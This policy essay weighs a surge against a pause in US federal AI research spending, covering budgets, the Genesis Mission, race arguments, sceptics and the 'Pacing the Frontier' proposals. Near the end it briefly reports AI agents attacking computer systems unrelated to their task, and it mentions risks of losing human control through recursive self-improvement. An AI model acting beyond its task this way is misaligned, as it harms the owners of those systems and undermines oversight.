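# Whether the United States Should Accelerate or Pause Government AI Research Spending While Timelines Are Uncertain

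## What the federal government spends on AI research, and what a surge or a pause would change

The United States government funds artificial intelligence (AI) research through about twenty agencies, including the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department. Together they report a few billion dollars a year. Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked whether the government's $3.3 billion for AI research in fiscal 2025 merits "a sharp increase or a cautious pause". He wrote the article, *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, in August 2025 for War on the Rocks, a national security publication.

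Whether to accelerate or pause spending depends partly on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which here means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Definitions differ, and Webster's is looser ("human-level intelligence"), so a forecast made under one definition may not hold under another. A timeline is a belief about when AGI will arrive, and it is most useful when stated as probabilities over a range of dates. For example, someone might put a 25% chance on AGI before 2030, 35% on the 2030s, and 40% on later or never. A single date, such as 2032, leaves out the uncertainty that budget planners need to consider.

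Webster sorts people in this debate into three camps. Sprinters think AGI is close and that the first country to build it will gain a lasting, perhaps permanent, advantage. Marathoners expect AI to change industries one after another and unevenly. They don't expect AGI by 2030 and think it may never arrive. Sceptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and fear overbuilding.

In Webster's article, the camps are divided mostly over data centres, electricity, chips and weapons programmes. Webster frames the question around research money but then mostly leaves it out. Inferring a research budget from a camp's position therefore takes extra work, starting with the $3.3 billion figure, which was never the amount the government spent.

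### The official record

The figure appears in the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024). It is the amount the president asked Congress to provide, 6.5% more than the $3.1 billion requested a year earlier. The council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies, reports each year what they spend on computing research under a programme called Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD).

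A later edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), published in May 2026, has better numbers, but the reader has to add up two parts. One covers programmes devoted to AI. The other, which the council calls cross-cutting, covers the AI portion of programmes mainly about something else, such as robotics, cybersecurity or handling very large data sets.

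| $ million | Fiscal 2024, actual | Fiscal 2025, estimated | Fiscal 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI programmes | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI portion of other programmes | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| **Total** | **3,911.3** | **4,191.3** | **2,822.8** |
| *National Institutes of Health* | 1,270.1 | 1,264.9 | 748.2 |
| *National Science Foundation* | 824.9 | 890.1 | 516.7 |
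| *Department of War (formerly Defense)* | 805.6 | 854.5 | 636.1 |
| *Department of Energy* | 467.5 | 645.7 | 530.9 |
| *All others* | 543.2 | 536.1 | 390.9 |

The War Department row includes the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and the Energy row includes the nuclear weapons agency. In the year Webster wrote about, agencies had roughly $4.2 billion for AI research, about 27% more than the president had requested.

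The health institutes spend the most on AI research. More than three quarters of their total is cross-cutting, and over half of that is for large-scale data management. Officials have to judge what fraction of a biomedical data programme counts as AI, and a stricter or looser judgement at this one agency could change the national figure by hundreds of millions of dollars. The tables also have no row for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, although its research arm takes part in the programme, so at least some intelligence research is not counted. "About $4 billion" is a fair summary of 2025 spending, and the decimals are mainly useful for comparing years.

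The total drops by $1.37 billion, almost exactly a third, from the 2025 estimate to the 2026 request. The National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation account for about two thirds of the drop. The National Science and Technology Council gives two main reasons for the decline across nearly all its research categories. One is that final spending in high-priority areas tends to exceed requests, because agencies later receive and fund more proposals that fit the administration's priorities. The other is that agencies are looking for efficiencies and savings.

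A rough test using the two supplements partly supports the first reason. Agencies ended up with about 26% more than the request in 2024 and about 27% more in 2025. If the same happened in 2026, a request of $2.82 billion would become about $3.6 billion, still some $600 million less than in 2025. By that estimate, the usual gap between requests and final amounts explains a bit more than half of the apparent fall, and the rest is a real proposed cut. The request itself fell by about 14% from 2025 to 2026, from $3.3 billion to $2.82 billion, which is a smaller drop than the headline figure of a third.

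The 2026 request did not cut AI more deeply than related research. The request for all NITRD research was $7.8 billion, also about a third below the estimated $11.6 billion for 2025. Within the AI total, dedicated AI programmes would lose 22% and the AI portion of other programmes would lose 46%. The administration appears to be partly shielding work labelled AI while cutting the wider computing and biomedical research in which a lot of AI work happens.

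From here on, a surge means a several-fold increase in federal AI research spending within a few years. Tripling the 2025 figure would bring it to about $12.6 billion a year, more than agencies had in 2025 for all computing and networking research. Holding it flat would keep it near $4.2 billion before inflation. The 2026 request, if enacted as written, would have cut it to $2.8 billion.

The official series ends with the request for fiscal 2026, which Congress did not have to enact as written. The May supplement came out more than halfway through that fiscal year but still shows only the request, with a footnote saying that final spending may differ. It shows nothing for 2027. Evidence of what came next has to be pieced together agency by agency, and the Energy Department's is the most instructive.

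### From request to money: the Genesis Mission

A federal research budget starts as a request from the president. Congress then writes twelve appropriations bills, which, once signed, give agencies money to spend. When the bills are late, as they usually are, Congress passes a continuing resolution that keeps agencies running at existing funding levels in the meantime. A figure in the news may come from any of these stages. Webster's $3.3 billion, for example, was a request that was reported as spending.

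President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 as an Energy Department programme to apply AI to science. Its stated aim is to double American scientific productivity within a decade. The department plans to combine data sets, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories on one platform, and to pay teams to use AI on more than 20 national problems in areas such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing. First-phase awards range from $500,000 to $750,000, and second-phase awards from $6 million to $15 million over three years.

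Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that, by the programme's first anniversary, around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies had pledged $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to models. The $5 billion exceeds the total that all agencies reported for AI research in 2025, so it almost certainly isn't one year of new research spending under the same definition.

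For fiscal 2027, the Department of Energy asked Congress for $1.2 billion for its new Office of AI and Quantum, which had no enacted funding in 2026. Most of the money would go to running three new AI supercomputers at the Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories and upgrading their buildings and power supply, and some would go to quantum computing. Zhang (2026) explained in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the department meant to repurpose funds Congress had already provided for regional hydrogen projects under the Biden-era infrastructure law. The $1.2 billion therefore did not appear in the department's headline budget. Even if fully funded, the request would have added less than 30% to the 2025 government-wide AI total, well short of a surge, and much of the money would have paid for operating the machines.

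Both chambers turned it down, Wilkinson reported, but they did not turn down Genesis. A Senate draft in November 2026 recommended up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three existing Energy Department offices, and the House energy bill would also raise support for AI. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the programme, said it was making good progress but was "limited by funding". He called it a decade-long effort that could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

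People disagree about whether Genesis takes money from other science. Days after the launch, the reporter Adrian Cho described physicists' fear that the Department of Energy's new AI and fusion offices would be carved out of the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences, leaving it with only the programs nobody else wanted. The 2027 budget request gave them reason for concern. It sought $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, $1.1 billion less than Congress had enacted for 2026, while the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* named AI a primary focus. Biological and environmental research would lose 54% of its funding, and the remaining environmental modelling would concentrate on AI and Genesis. The division that funds scientific computing would lose only 1% overall, though Zhang found cuts to mathematics and computing research within it.

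*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that the department had awarded $320 million to build the platform and invited bids for $294 million more. Most of that money came from the department's regular annual appropriations, including funding for work the Office of Science was already supporting, or from funds the national laboratories set aside for research of their own choosing. In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang 2026), Under Secretary Gil disputed reports that the office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

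The fear fits the administration's request better than it fits anything Congress has agreed to. According to the House Appropriations Committee's summary, the House bill would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, $125 million more than the committee's figure for 2026. IFP's observation holds whatever Congress decides. When a laboratory's existing AI project becomes a Genesis project, the Genesis total rises but the amount of research does not. Total spending across agencies would show whether a surge has begun, and announcements are a poor guide to that total.

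None of the 2027 figures was law in early December 2026. Congress had postponed the decision in September by passing a stopgap that ran to 11 December, as CBS News reported in *Congress passes funding bill to avoid October shutdown, pushing fight past midterms* (2026). By the end of November, few people expected the regular bills to pass in time. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quoted Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, who had heard nobody talk of finishing them and expected another stopgap into February or March. Without the regular bills or another stopgap, agencies would face their third funding lapse of the year.

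On 8 December, three days before funding was due to expire, House appropriators released a bill to extend current funding to 19 March 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) lists two full-year bills attached to it, one for military construction and veterans and one for Congress. Neither covers energy or science. Senate leaders were still working on a much larger package. According to Rosenberg (2026), in *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill*, it was still unclear that day how Congress would avoid a possible shutdown.

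Under the House plan, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would keep their 2026 funding levels until nearly halfway through fiscal 2027. Lawmakers can write exceptions, known as anomalies, into a stopgap funding bill, and the White House had asked for some, including for missile defence and wildfire fighting. Without an exception, neither an agreed increase nor an agreed cut takes effect until a full-year bill passes. Changes to the research budget in response to news about AI can therefore be delayed this long before an agency issues any new grants.

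### The National Science Foundation: cuts requested, funding held

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, mostly at universities, has the widest gap between requested and enacted funding. In the National Science and Technology Council's tables, its AI research falls from $890 million in 2025 to $517 million in the 2026 request, a cut of 42%. Congress rejected the proposed cut to the foundation's overall budget, which *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) put at about $8.8 billion in both 2025 and 2026. If AI kept its share of that budget, roughly a tenth, the foundation's spending on AI research in 2026 would have been close to the 2025 level and far above the request. The actual amount could be higher or lower, depending on how the foundation divided its 2026 budget.

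The administration tried again with its 2027 request, which proposed $4.0 billion for the foundation, a cut of about 55%. Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden, told Liu that the Genesis awards were good but worried about a $300 million announcement arriving alongside a cut of that size. He argued that the two agencies do different jobs. The foundation spent decades supporting the research that became modern AI, he said, and future advances may come from biologists, mathematicians or cognitive scientists as much as from AI specialists. A foundation spokesperson replied that the foundation's work and the Energy Department's complement each other.

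The Trump administration has twice requested deep cuts to the foundation's budget. One request was refused and the other is undecided, so the requests are a poor predictor of what the foundation will spend. They may still do some damage by making universities cautious about recruiting, though Liu's evidence for this is thin. A research scholar at the University of North Carolina said that a shortage of funds had led its computer science department to limit recruitment to three graduate researchers. That limit began in 2024, before either request, so the requests cannot have started it.

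### Three things called a pause

Webster's "cautious pause" is about government money, and this section uses "spending pause" to mean either a freeze or a cut. A freeze holds federal AI research spending at its current level. Congress can impose one without anyone arguing for it, by passing another continuing resolution. Agencies can continue much of their current work, but anything new has to replace something old, and inflation slowly reduces what the budget can buy. A cut reduces spending, as the 2026 request would have done, and forces agencies to choose which projects and people to drop. A freeze is much easier to undo because an agency can spend more the next year on a team that still exists.

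A development pause is a halt or limit on building stronger AI systems, whoever pays for them. Most people who call for "pausing AI" mean this. An appropriations bill is the wrong tool for it, because companies build the most capable systems with their own and their investors' money. Private AI investment in the United States came to $109 billion in 2024, by Webster's figure. A development pause would need a law, a treaty or an agreement among the companies.

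The two kinds of pause are independent. Someone could want companies to stop training stronger models and also want the federal government to triple its spending on AI safety research. A government could also cut its own research while urging industry to move faster, and the 2026 request came close to that. It proposed a third less for AI research than agencies had in 2025, in a document that lists "U.S. global dominance in AI" as one of the research's aims.

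## The case for a sharp increase

Expert commissions, think tanks and senators have urged Congress to spend far more on AI, using two separate arguments. The race argument is that the timeline to AGI is short, so Washington should put AI ahead of nearly everything else so that the United States builds AGI first. The underfunding argument, which applies on any timeline, is that companies spend too little on open research, university computing, training and the science of testing AI because much of the benefit goes to others, so the government should pay.

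The two arguments lead to different budgets. A race programme would spend most of its money on contracts with AI companies, while a programme to fix underfunding would mainly fund universities and national laboratories through the science agencies.

### The race to build AGI first

The top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission advises Congress on relations with China, and all 12 members voted for the report. The report defines AGI as systems that at least match people in every cognitive domain and surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". That is much harder than matching people at most work, so AGI in this sense could arrive years after systems that can do most work as well as people.

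Under the proposal, Congress would authorise and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority level in the system that moves defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. The recommendation has no budget, end date or lead agency. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch, and that the original Manhattan Project and Apollo also worked through contracts with industry. Asked about humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government have AGI than the Chinese government.

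In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that studies technology competition, proposed several parallel "moonshot" programmes in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president. One would build a large AI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, with a general in charge, because the military can get permits and build quickly. A steering committee of scientists and technologists would have six months to get the programmes going. Over the longer term, a national infrastructure bank would attract private capital with cheap loans, guarantees and equity. The think tank called its plan affordable but did not estimate its cost, even though it wanted the government to fund a series of "Manhattan-like programs".

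It argued for urgency because the United States led China in some areas but trailed in others. American companies led in models, and private AI investment in the United States in 2023 was almost nine times China's. But China generated about twice as much electricity and had two institutes in Beijing openly working towards AGI, while the United States had no named national programme.

According to Webster, sprinters would have to rank AGI above every other long-term national security investment, which could mean scaling back or scrapping the Next Generation Air Dominance fighter or the next attack submarine. If AGI then failed to arrive, the United States would have lost hundreds of billions of dollars and China could cement its industrial lead. Those sums are far larger than the roughly $4.2 billion that agencies had for AI research in 2025. Much of the money in a race programme would also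 go towards buying computing and finished systems, which doesn't count as research spending.

### Testing the race argument

The race argument needs three things to be true: AGI is near, being first lasts, and public money is what's missing.

Webster judged in August 2025 that the United States was unlikely to acquire AGI in the near term. Sprinters can reply that AI has consistently advanced faster than experts forecast, as Webster concedes, and that even a modest chance of early AGI justifies preparing when so much is at stake. That is a fair reply, but a short timeline also makes the money less useful. If AGI is two years away, a grant programme that Congress funds next year will barely have hired its researchers by then. The government could avoid this delay by paying companies that already have staff and data centres, and by using priority ratings, which need no new laboratories. This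 answers the objection for a Manhattan-style programme but does little to justify a surge in ordinary research grants.

The claim that an early lead would last is harder to defend. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Leads in AI have been shorter. The Special Competitive Studies Project's own memo cites a report that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. Sprinters answer that AGI would be different because it could speed up AI research itself. Suppose a system makes research ten times faster and one country has it six months before its rival. In those six months the leader does research that would previously have taken five years. But once the rival builds or steals a similar system, it speeds up too, and it may still be only six months behind. The lead would become permanent only if the leader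 used those months to hold the rival back, or if the faster research gave it some decisive power before the rival caught up. Sprinters seem to recognise this, since Webster's version of their strategy includes measures to stunt Chinese AGI development.

People also disagree about whether China is in this race. Jacob Helberg, another member of the commission, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (ThePrint). Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI and are not aiming for AGI. Webster found little public evidence that the Chinese state sees an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat. The Obsolete Newsletter called the commission's evidence "threadbare".

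Kuiken answers that the United States should expect China's progress to surprise it and shouldn't wait for its intelligence agencies to report a Chinese lead. That is a sensible reason to prepare but a poor reason to scrap a fighter programme. If a lack of evidence for a race isn't reassuring, it's hard to see what finding could show that there isn't one.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a lack of public money is holding AI back. Tripling federal AI research would add about $8.4 billion a year, less than 8% of the $109 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2024. Helberg told Reuters that energy infrastructure was a significant bottleneck for training large models and suggested streamlining permits for data centres, which costs the government very little. The best reply is that a public programme can get things private investors can't, such as priority for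 scarce parts, secure military sites, and AGI that the government controls. But these require legal powers and purchasing contracts rather than larger research grants.

All three steps have to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving before 2030, that being first would then have a 50% chance of bringing a lasting advantage, and that a $100 billion programme would raise America's chance of being first by five percentage points. The programme would have about a 0.6% chance of securing a lasting advantage that America would otherwise miss (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.05). Leaving aside any danger from building AGI faster, it would be worth its cost only if that advantage were worth more than $16 trillion.

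Many supporters of a sharp increase would say that it is, so doubts about timing alone don't defeat their argument. The five points matter more, because if American companies would be first anyway, or if electricity is what holds them back, the money adds nothing, however large the benefit of being first.

### How likely a government-led project is

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* draws on a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming it is built in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if officials decided when to start and stop developing the system and the government acquired the final model.

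The average estimate was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. The 34% breaks down as follows:

| Form of government-led project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Government leads a consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| Government hires a single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory builds the system | 4% |
| Government nationalises a company partway through | 4% |
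| Government legally compels a company to build it | 3% |

The participants saw competition with China as the main reason for a government project, and tight budgets and a lack of in-house expertise as reasons against one. They also thought that AI might pass the tenfold threshold too quickly, and with too little notice, for officials to react. Historical precedent offered little guidance because the answer depends on which cases count as similar. In a set of 35 past American innovations, the government led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the AI developments.

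Discussion hardly changed anyone's estimate. With only eleven participants and such a wide interval, the 34% mostly means that a government-led project is plausible but less likely than not. It doesn't measure whether such a project would be wise. It also excludes some of what the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission might get, because an effort in which Congress paid companies to move faster but left them in control would not count as government-led.

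By the same estimate, a private company has about a two-in-three chance of building the system without the government in charge. Officials would then have to judge the safety and reliability of a system they had not built. Public research into how AI works would help them do that, whenever AGI arrives.

### The research companies leave undone

A company has little reason to pay for research that its rivals can use for free. In the 1980s, the National Science Foundation funded early work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2024) credits that work with helping to make today's chatbots possible. No company could have counted on profiting from it decades later.

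In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, argued in *Accelerating AI Innovation* that commercial priorities had concentrated research on machine learning at the expense of other approaches. It also found that universities were losing people to industry, which hired 57% of new AI PhDs in North America in 2019, and that many universities could not afford the computing that modern AI needs. The commission argued that the government had to step in.

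*Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) extends the argument to the science of AI, meaning research into how models work, when they fail and how to test them. Companies do some of this research. Anthropic, for example, has a method for translating a model's internal calculations into ordinary language, but it takes vast amounts of computing that the company could otherwise use for products. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who are law professors, argue that the military and private firms will be slow to adopt the most powerful models until they trust them. On that view, research on safety and testing would speed up the use of AI as well as reduce its risks.

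Companies now do a great deal of basic AI research themselves, but the large American ones have become more secretive about it, as the Special Competitive Studies Project noted in its memo. Research that stays inside one company benefits everyone else much less.

### Where the $32 billion target came from

The 2021 commission asked Congress to double non-defence AI research spending every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Agencies had spent just under $1 billion in fiscal 2020. Five doublings from about $1 billion in 2021 would reach the target, and spending over those five years would total about $62 billion.

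The money would have gone mainly to the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NASA, and a new National Technology Foundation to turn science into working technology. It would have paid for basic and applied research, fellowships, computing and more university-based AI institutes. The American Institute of Physics reported that the commission wanted defence research, which was funded separately, to reach $8 billion a year by 2025. Defense Daily reported a further request for about $30 billion over five years for microelectronics.

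The commission chose $32 billion because it would bring federal spending on AI close to federal spending on biomedical research. It did not add up the cost of particular projects, and the items it did specify were often small. For instance, it wanted to triple the number of national AI institutes. The National Science Foundation had funded seven in 2020 at $4 million a year each, so 21 would cost $84 million a year, about a quarter of 1% of the target.

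In May 2024, four senators from both parties revived the figure in a policy roadmap, published as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They wanted to reach the commission's level "as soon as possible", partly through emergency appropriations, but they described it as at least $32 billion a year for AI "innovation". Their priorities for emergency money went well beyond research and included chip programmes that Congress had approved but not fully funded, better computers for the export control bureau, cybersecurity grants for local elections, and modern software for government services. Ambrose (2024), in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*, noted on the day of publication that some of the money would go to these broader priorities. The senators' plan would therefore have funded less AI research than the commission's for the same amount of money.

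Actual spending never came close to the commission's path:

| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Non-defence AI research | Share of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion | 39% |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimated) | 21% |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (requested) | 7% |

The spending column shows the official totals minus the War Department's share. It still includes some nuclear weapons research at the Energy Department, so the true non-defence figures are slightly lower. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also gives about $3.3 billion for 2025. If Congress kept AI research funding near its 2025 level in 2026, spending would be about a tenth of the target, as Frazier and Rozenshtein also estimate.

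Raising spending to $32 billion would be almost a tenfold increase from the 2025 level. The underfunding argument gives good reasons to spend more, but it doesn't show that $32 billion is the right amount. The right amount depends on what extra public research produces and how quickly universities and laboratories can use the money.

### Shared computing and the CREATE AI Act

The National AI Research Resource is the clearest example of what the money would buy. It gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data and training that they could not afford alone. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024, with contributions from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, it supported more than 600 research and education projects in two years. In one project, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette studied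 the security problems of AI coding assistants.

The resource meets only a fraction of the demand. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote an estimate that the private sector invests about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the resource. That ratio is not very informative, because it compares one small programme with all private AI investment, including spending on commercial products. Unmet requests from researchers would measure the need better.

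Government Executive (2026) reported that the National Science Foundation is making the pilot, which was due to end in January 2026, permanent. The foundation awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) to set up and run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. At $7 million a year, the award mostly pays for coordination, user support and training, and would not buy much computing. In August 2026 the foundation also announced $100 million for state and regional AI computing hubs.

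The CREATE AI Act would establish the resource in law. Committees in both chambers approved an earlier version in 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it did not become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in the House in 2025 (Computing Research Association, *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced*, 2025). Four senators introduced it in the Senate in April 2026 (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans*, 2026).

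The House Science Committee approved the House bill 29–0 in June 2026. The Senate bill was still in committee that month, according to BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), and neither chamber appears to have held a floor vote since. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a third Congress. Passing it would make the resource harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to fund it each year.

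At the same meeting, the committee unanimously approved a bill on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing AI models. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would write the centre into law and authorise funding, which permits spending but doesn't provide the money. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed raising the authorised level to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment.

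These are the parts of the underfunding argument that Congress and the science agencies have come closest to acting on, and they would cost little. If the government gave the testing centre $100 million, funded the operations centre for a year, and spent all the money for the regional hubs in that same year, the total would be about $207 million, or 5% of what agencies had for AI research in 2025.

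## The two cases for a pause

People who want restraint on AI fall into two groups with nearly opposite reasons. Sceptics think AGI is decades away, or too vague to aim at, and expect much of the money spent on it to be wasted. Safety advocates think very capable AI may arrive soon and do great harm, so they want companies to slow down or stop. A sudden jump in what AI can do would weaken the sceptics' case and strengthen the safety advocates'.

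The best-known sceptics want different research, and most of the safety proposals would require more government spending, so neither group is mainly asking for a cut in federal research.

### Why the sceptics fear waste

Webster names Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Gary Marcus as sceptics who warn that treating AI as a moonshot puts capital in the wrong place. Overbuilding could leave data centres without customers, inflate demand for electricity, and spread losses through the financial system if an investment bubble burst. Webster says a sceptical government would fund AI only where the benefits were beyond dispute, and would spend more on ships and long-range missiles.

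The sceptics' own writing is more supportive of public research than this suggests. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better AI model likewise changes little until people build products with it and organisations adapt, and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

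They recommended more funding for research on AI's risks and benefits. They thought safety researchers focused too much on what models could do in principle and knew too little about what happens after release, such as how criminals actually use AI.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that making language models bigger will not by itself produce reliable reasoning. He wants researchers to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. Testifying to the Senate in May 2023, he called for funding AI that can reason about what it is doing, and suggested an international safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. He had also signed an open letter that spring seeking a six-month pause in training the strongest models, so he belongs partly to both groups.

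A pause in federal spending would do little to prevent overbuilding, because the sums involved are small next to private investment. Even the cut in the 2026 request equals only about 1% of a year's private investment in American AI. An unsuccessful university grant also doesn't leave an idle data centre behind. The sceptics' worry applies better to federal spending on hardware, such as the Energy Department's new AI supercomputers, or to spending that favours AI at the expense of other science, as the department's 2027 request did.

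### If the sceptics are wrong

Webster calls scepticism the riskiest of the three strategies. If AI proved decisive, a government that had held back would have few hedges beyond monitoring, and officials might recognise a breakthrough late. The United States would then have to accept Chinese dominance or spend more to catch up than it would have spent earlier. To show how fast AI can advance, Webster notes that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in under two years.

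That price fall partly supports the sceptics' case, because a latecomer can buy last year's capability for very little. But it can't buy the newest systems as cheaply, or quickly hire researchers if none have been trained. Webster's objection is therefore strong against a deep cut but much weaker against a steady research budget, which keeps researchers at work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also offers a partial answer. They want governments to invest in resilience, such as stronger cyber defences and better reporting of harm, which would be useful whether AI advanced slowly or quickly. But these measures would not give the United States a leading AI model, and the lack of one is the loss Webster has in mind.

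Later evidence has weakened the sceptics' case for a timeline of several decades more than their claim that adoption will be slow. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Much real work is not well specified, but the finding makes such a long timeline harder to defend. Adoption could still be slow, because hospitals and factories may change slowly even if models improve quickly.

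### Pacing the Frontier

The second group includes many of the people building the technology. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison counted them later. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

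In their open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The letter would not make anyone slow down now. Mowshowitz strongly endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and described it as preparation for future coordination. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and "slightly vague".

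The signatories turned to Washington because each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people acting in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The companies might all be safer if they all slowed down, but any company that slows down alone falls behind the others.

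The federal government already had some power to delay or restrict AI models. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. But those measures governed who could use a finished model, and the signatories were worried about how fast companies build the next one.

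### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's requests grew over 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating powerful AI models somewhat as the government regulates aircraft. Any model built with more than a set amount of computing would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency or licensed private bodies could do the testing, and the government could block a model's release. Anthropic's framework of the same name puts these duties on "frontier developers", the companies that build the most capable systems.

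By September, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could hijack computers across the whole internet.

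His plan had three steps, and training would continue throughout. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

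Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models fail in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of that study could greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, a delay is valuable only if enough people are paid to do safety research during it.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It had five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and an agency could extend the wait. The government could also block a model's training or release if the risk to the public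 was unacceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the provisions on waiting and blocking.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment and delayed training its next model by six weeks. However, Lifland's group expects that delay to hold back dangerous capabilities by only days.

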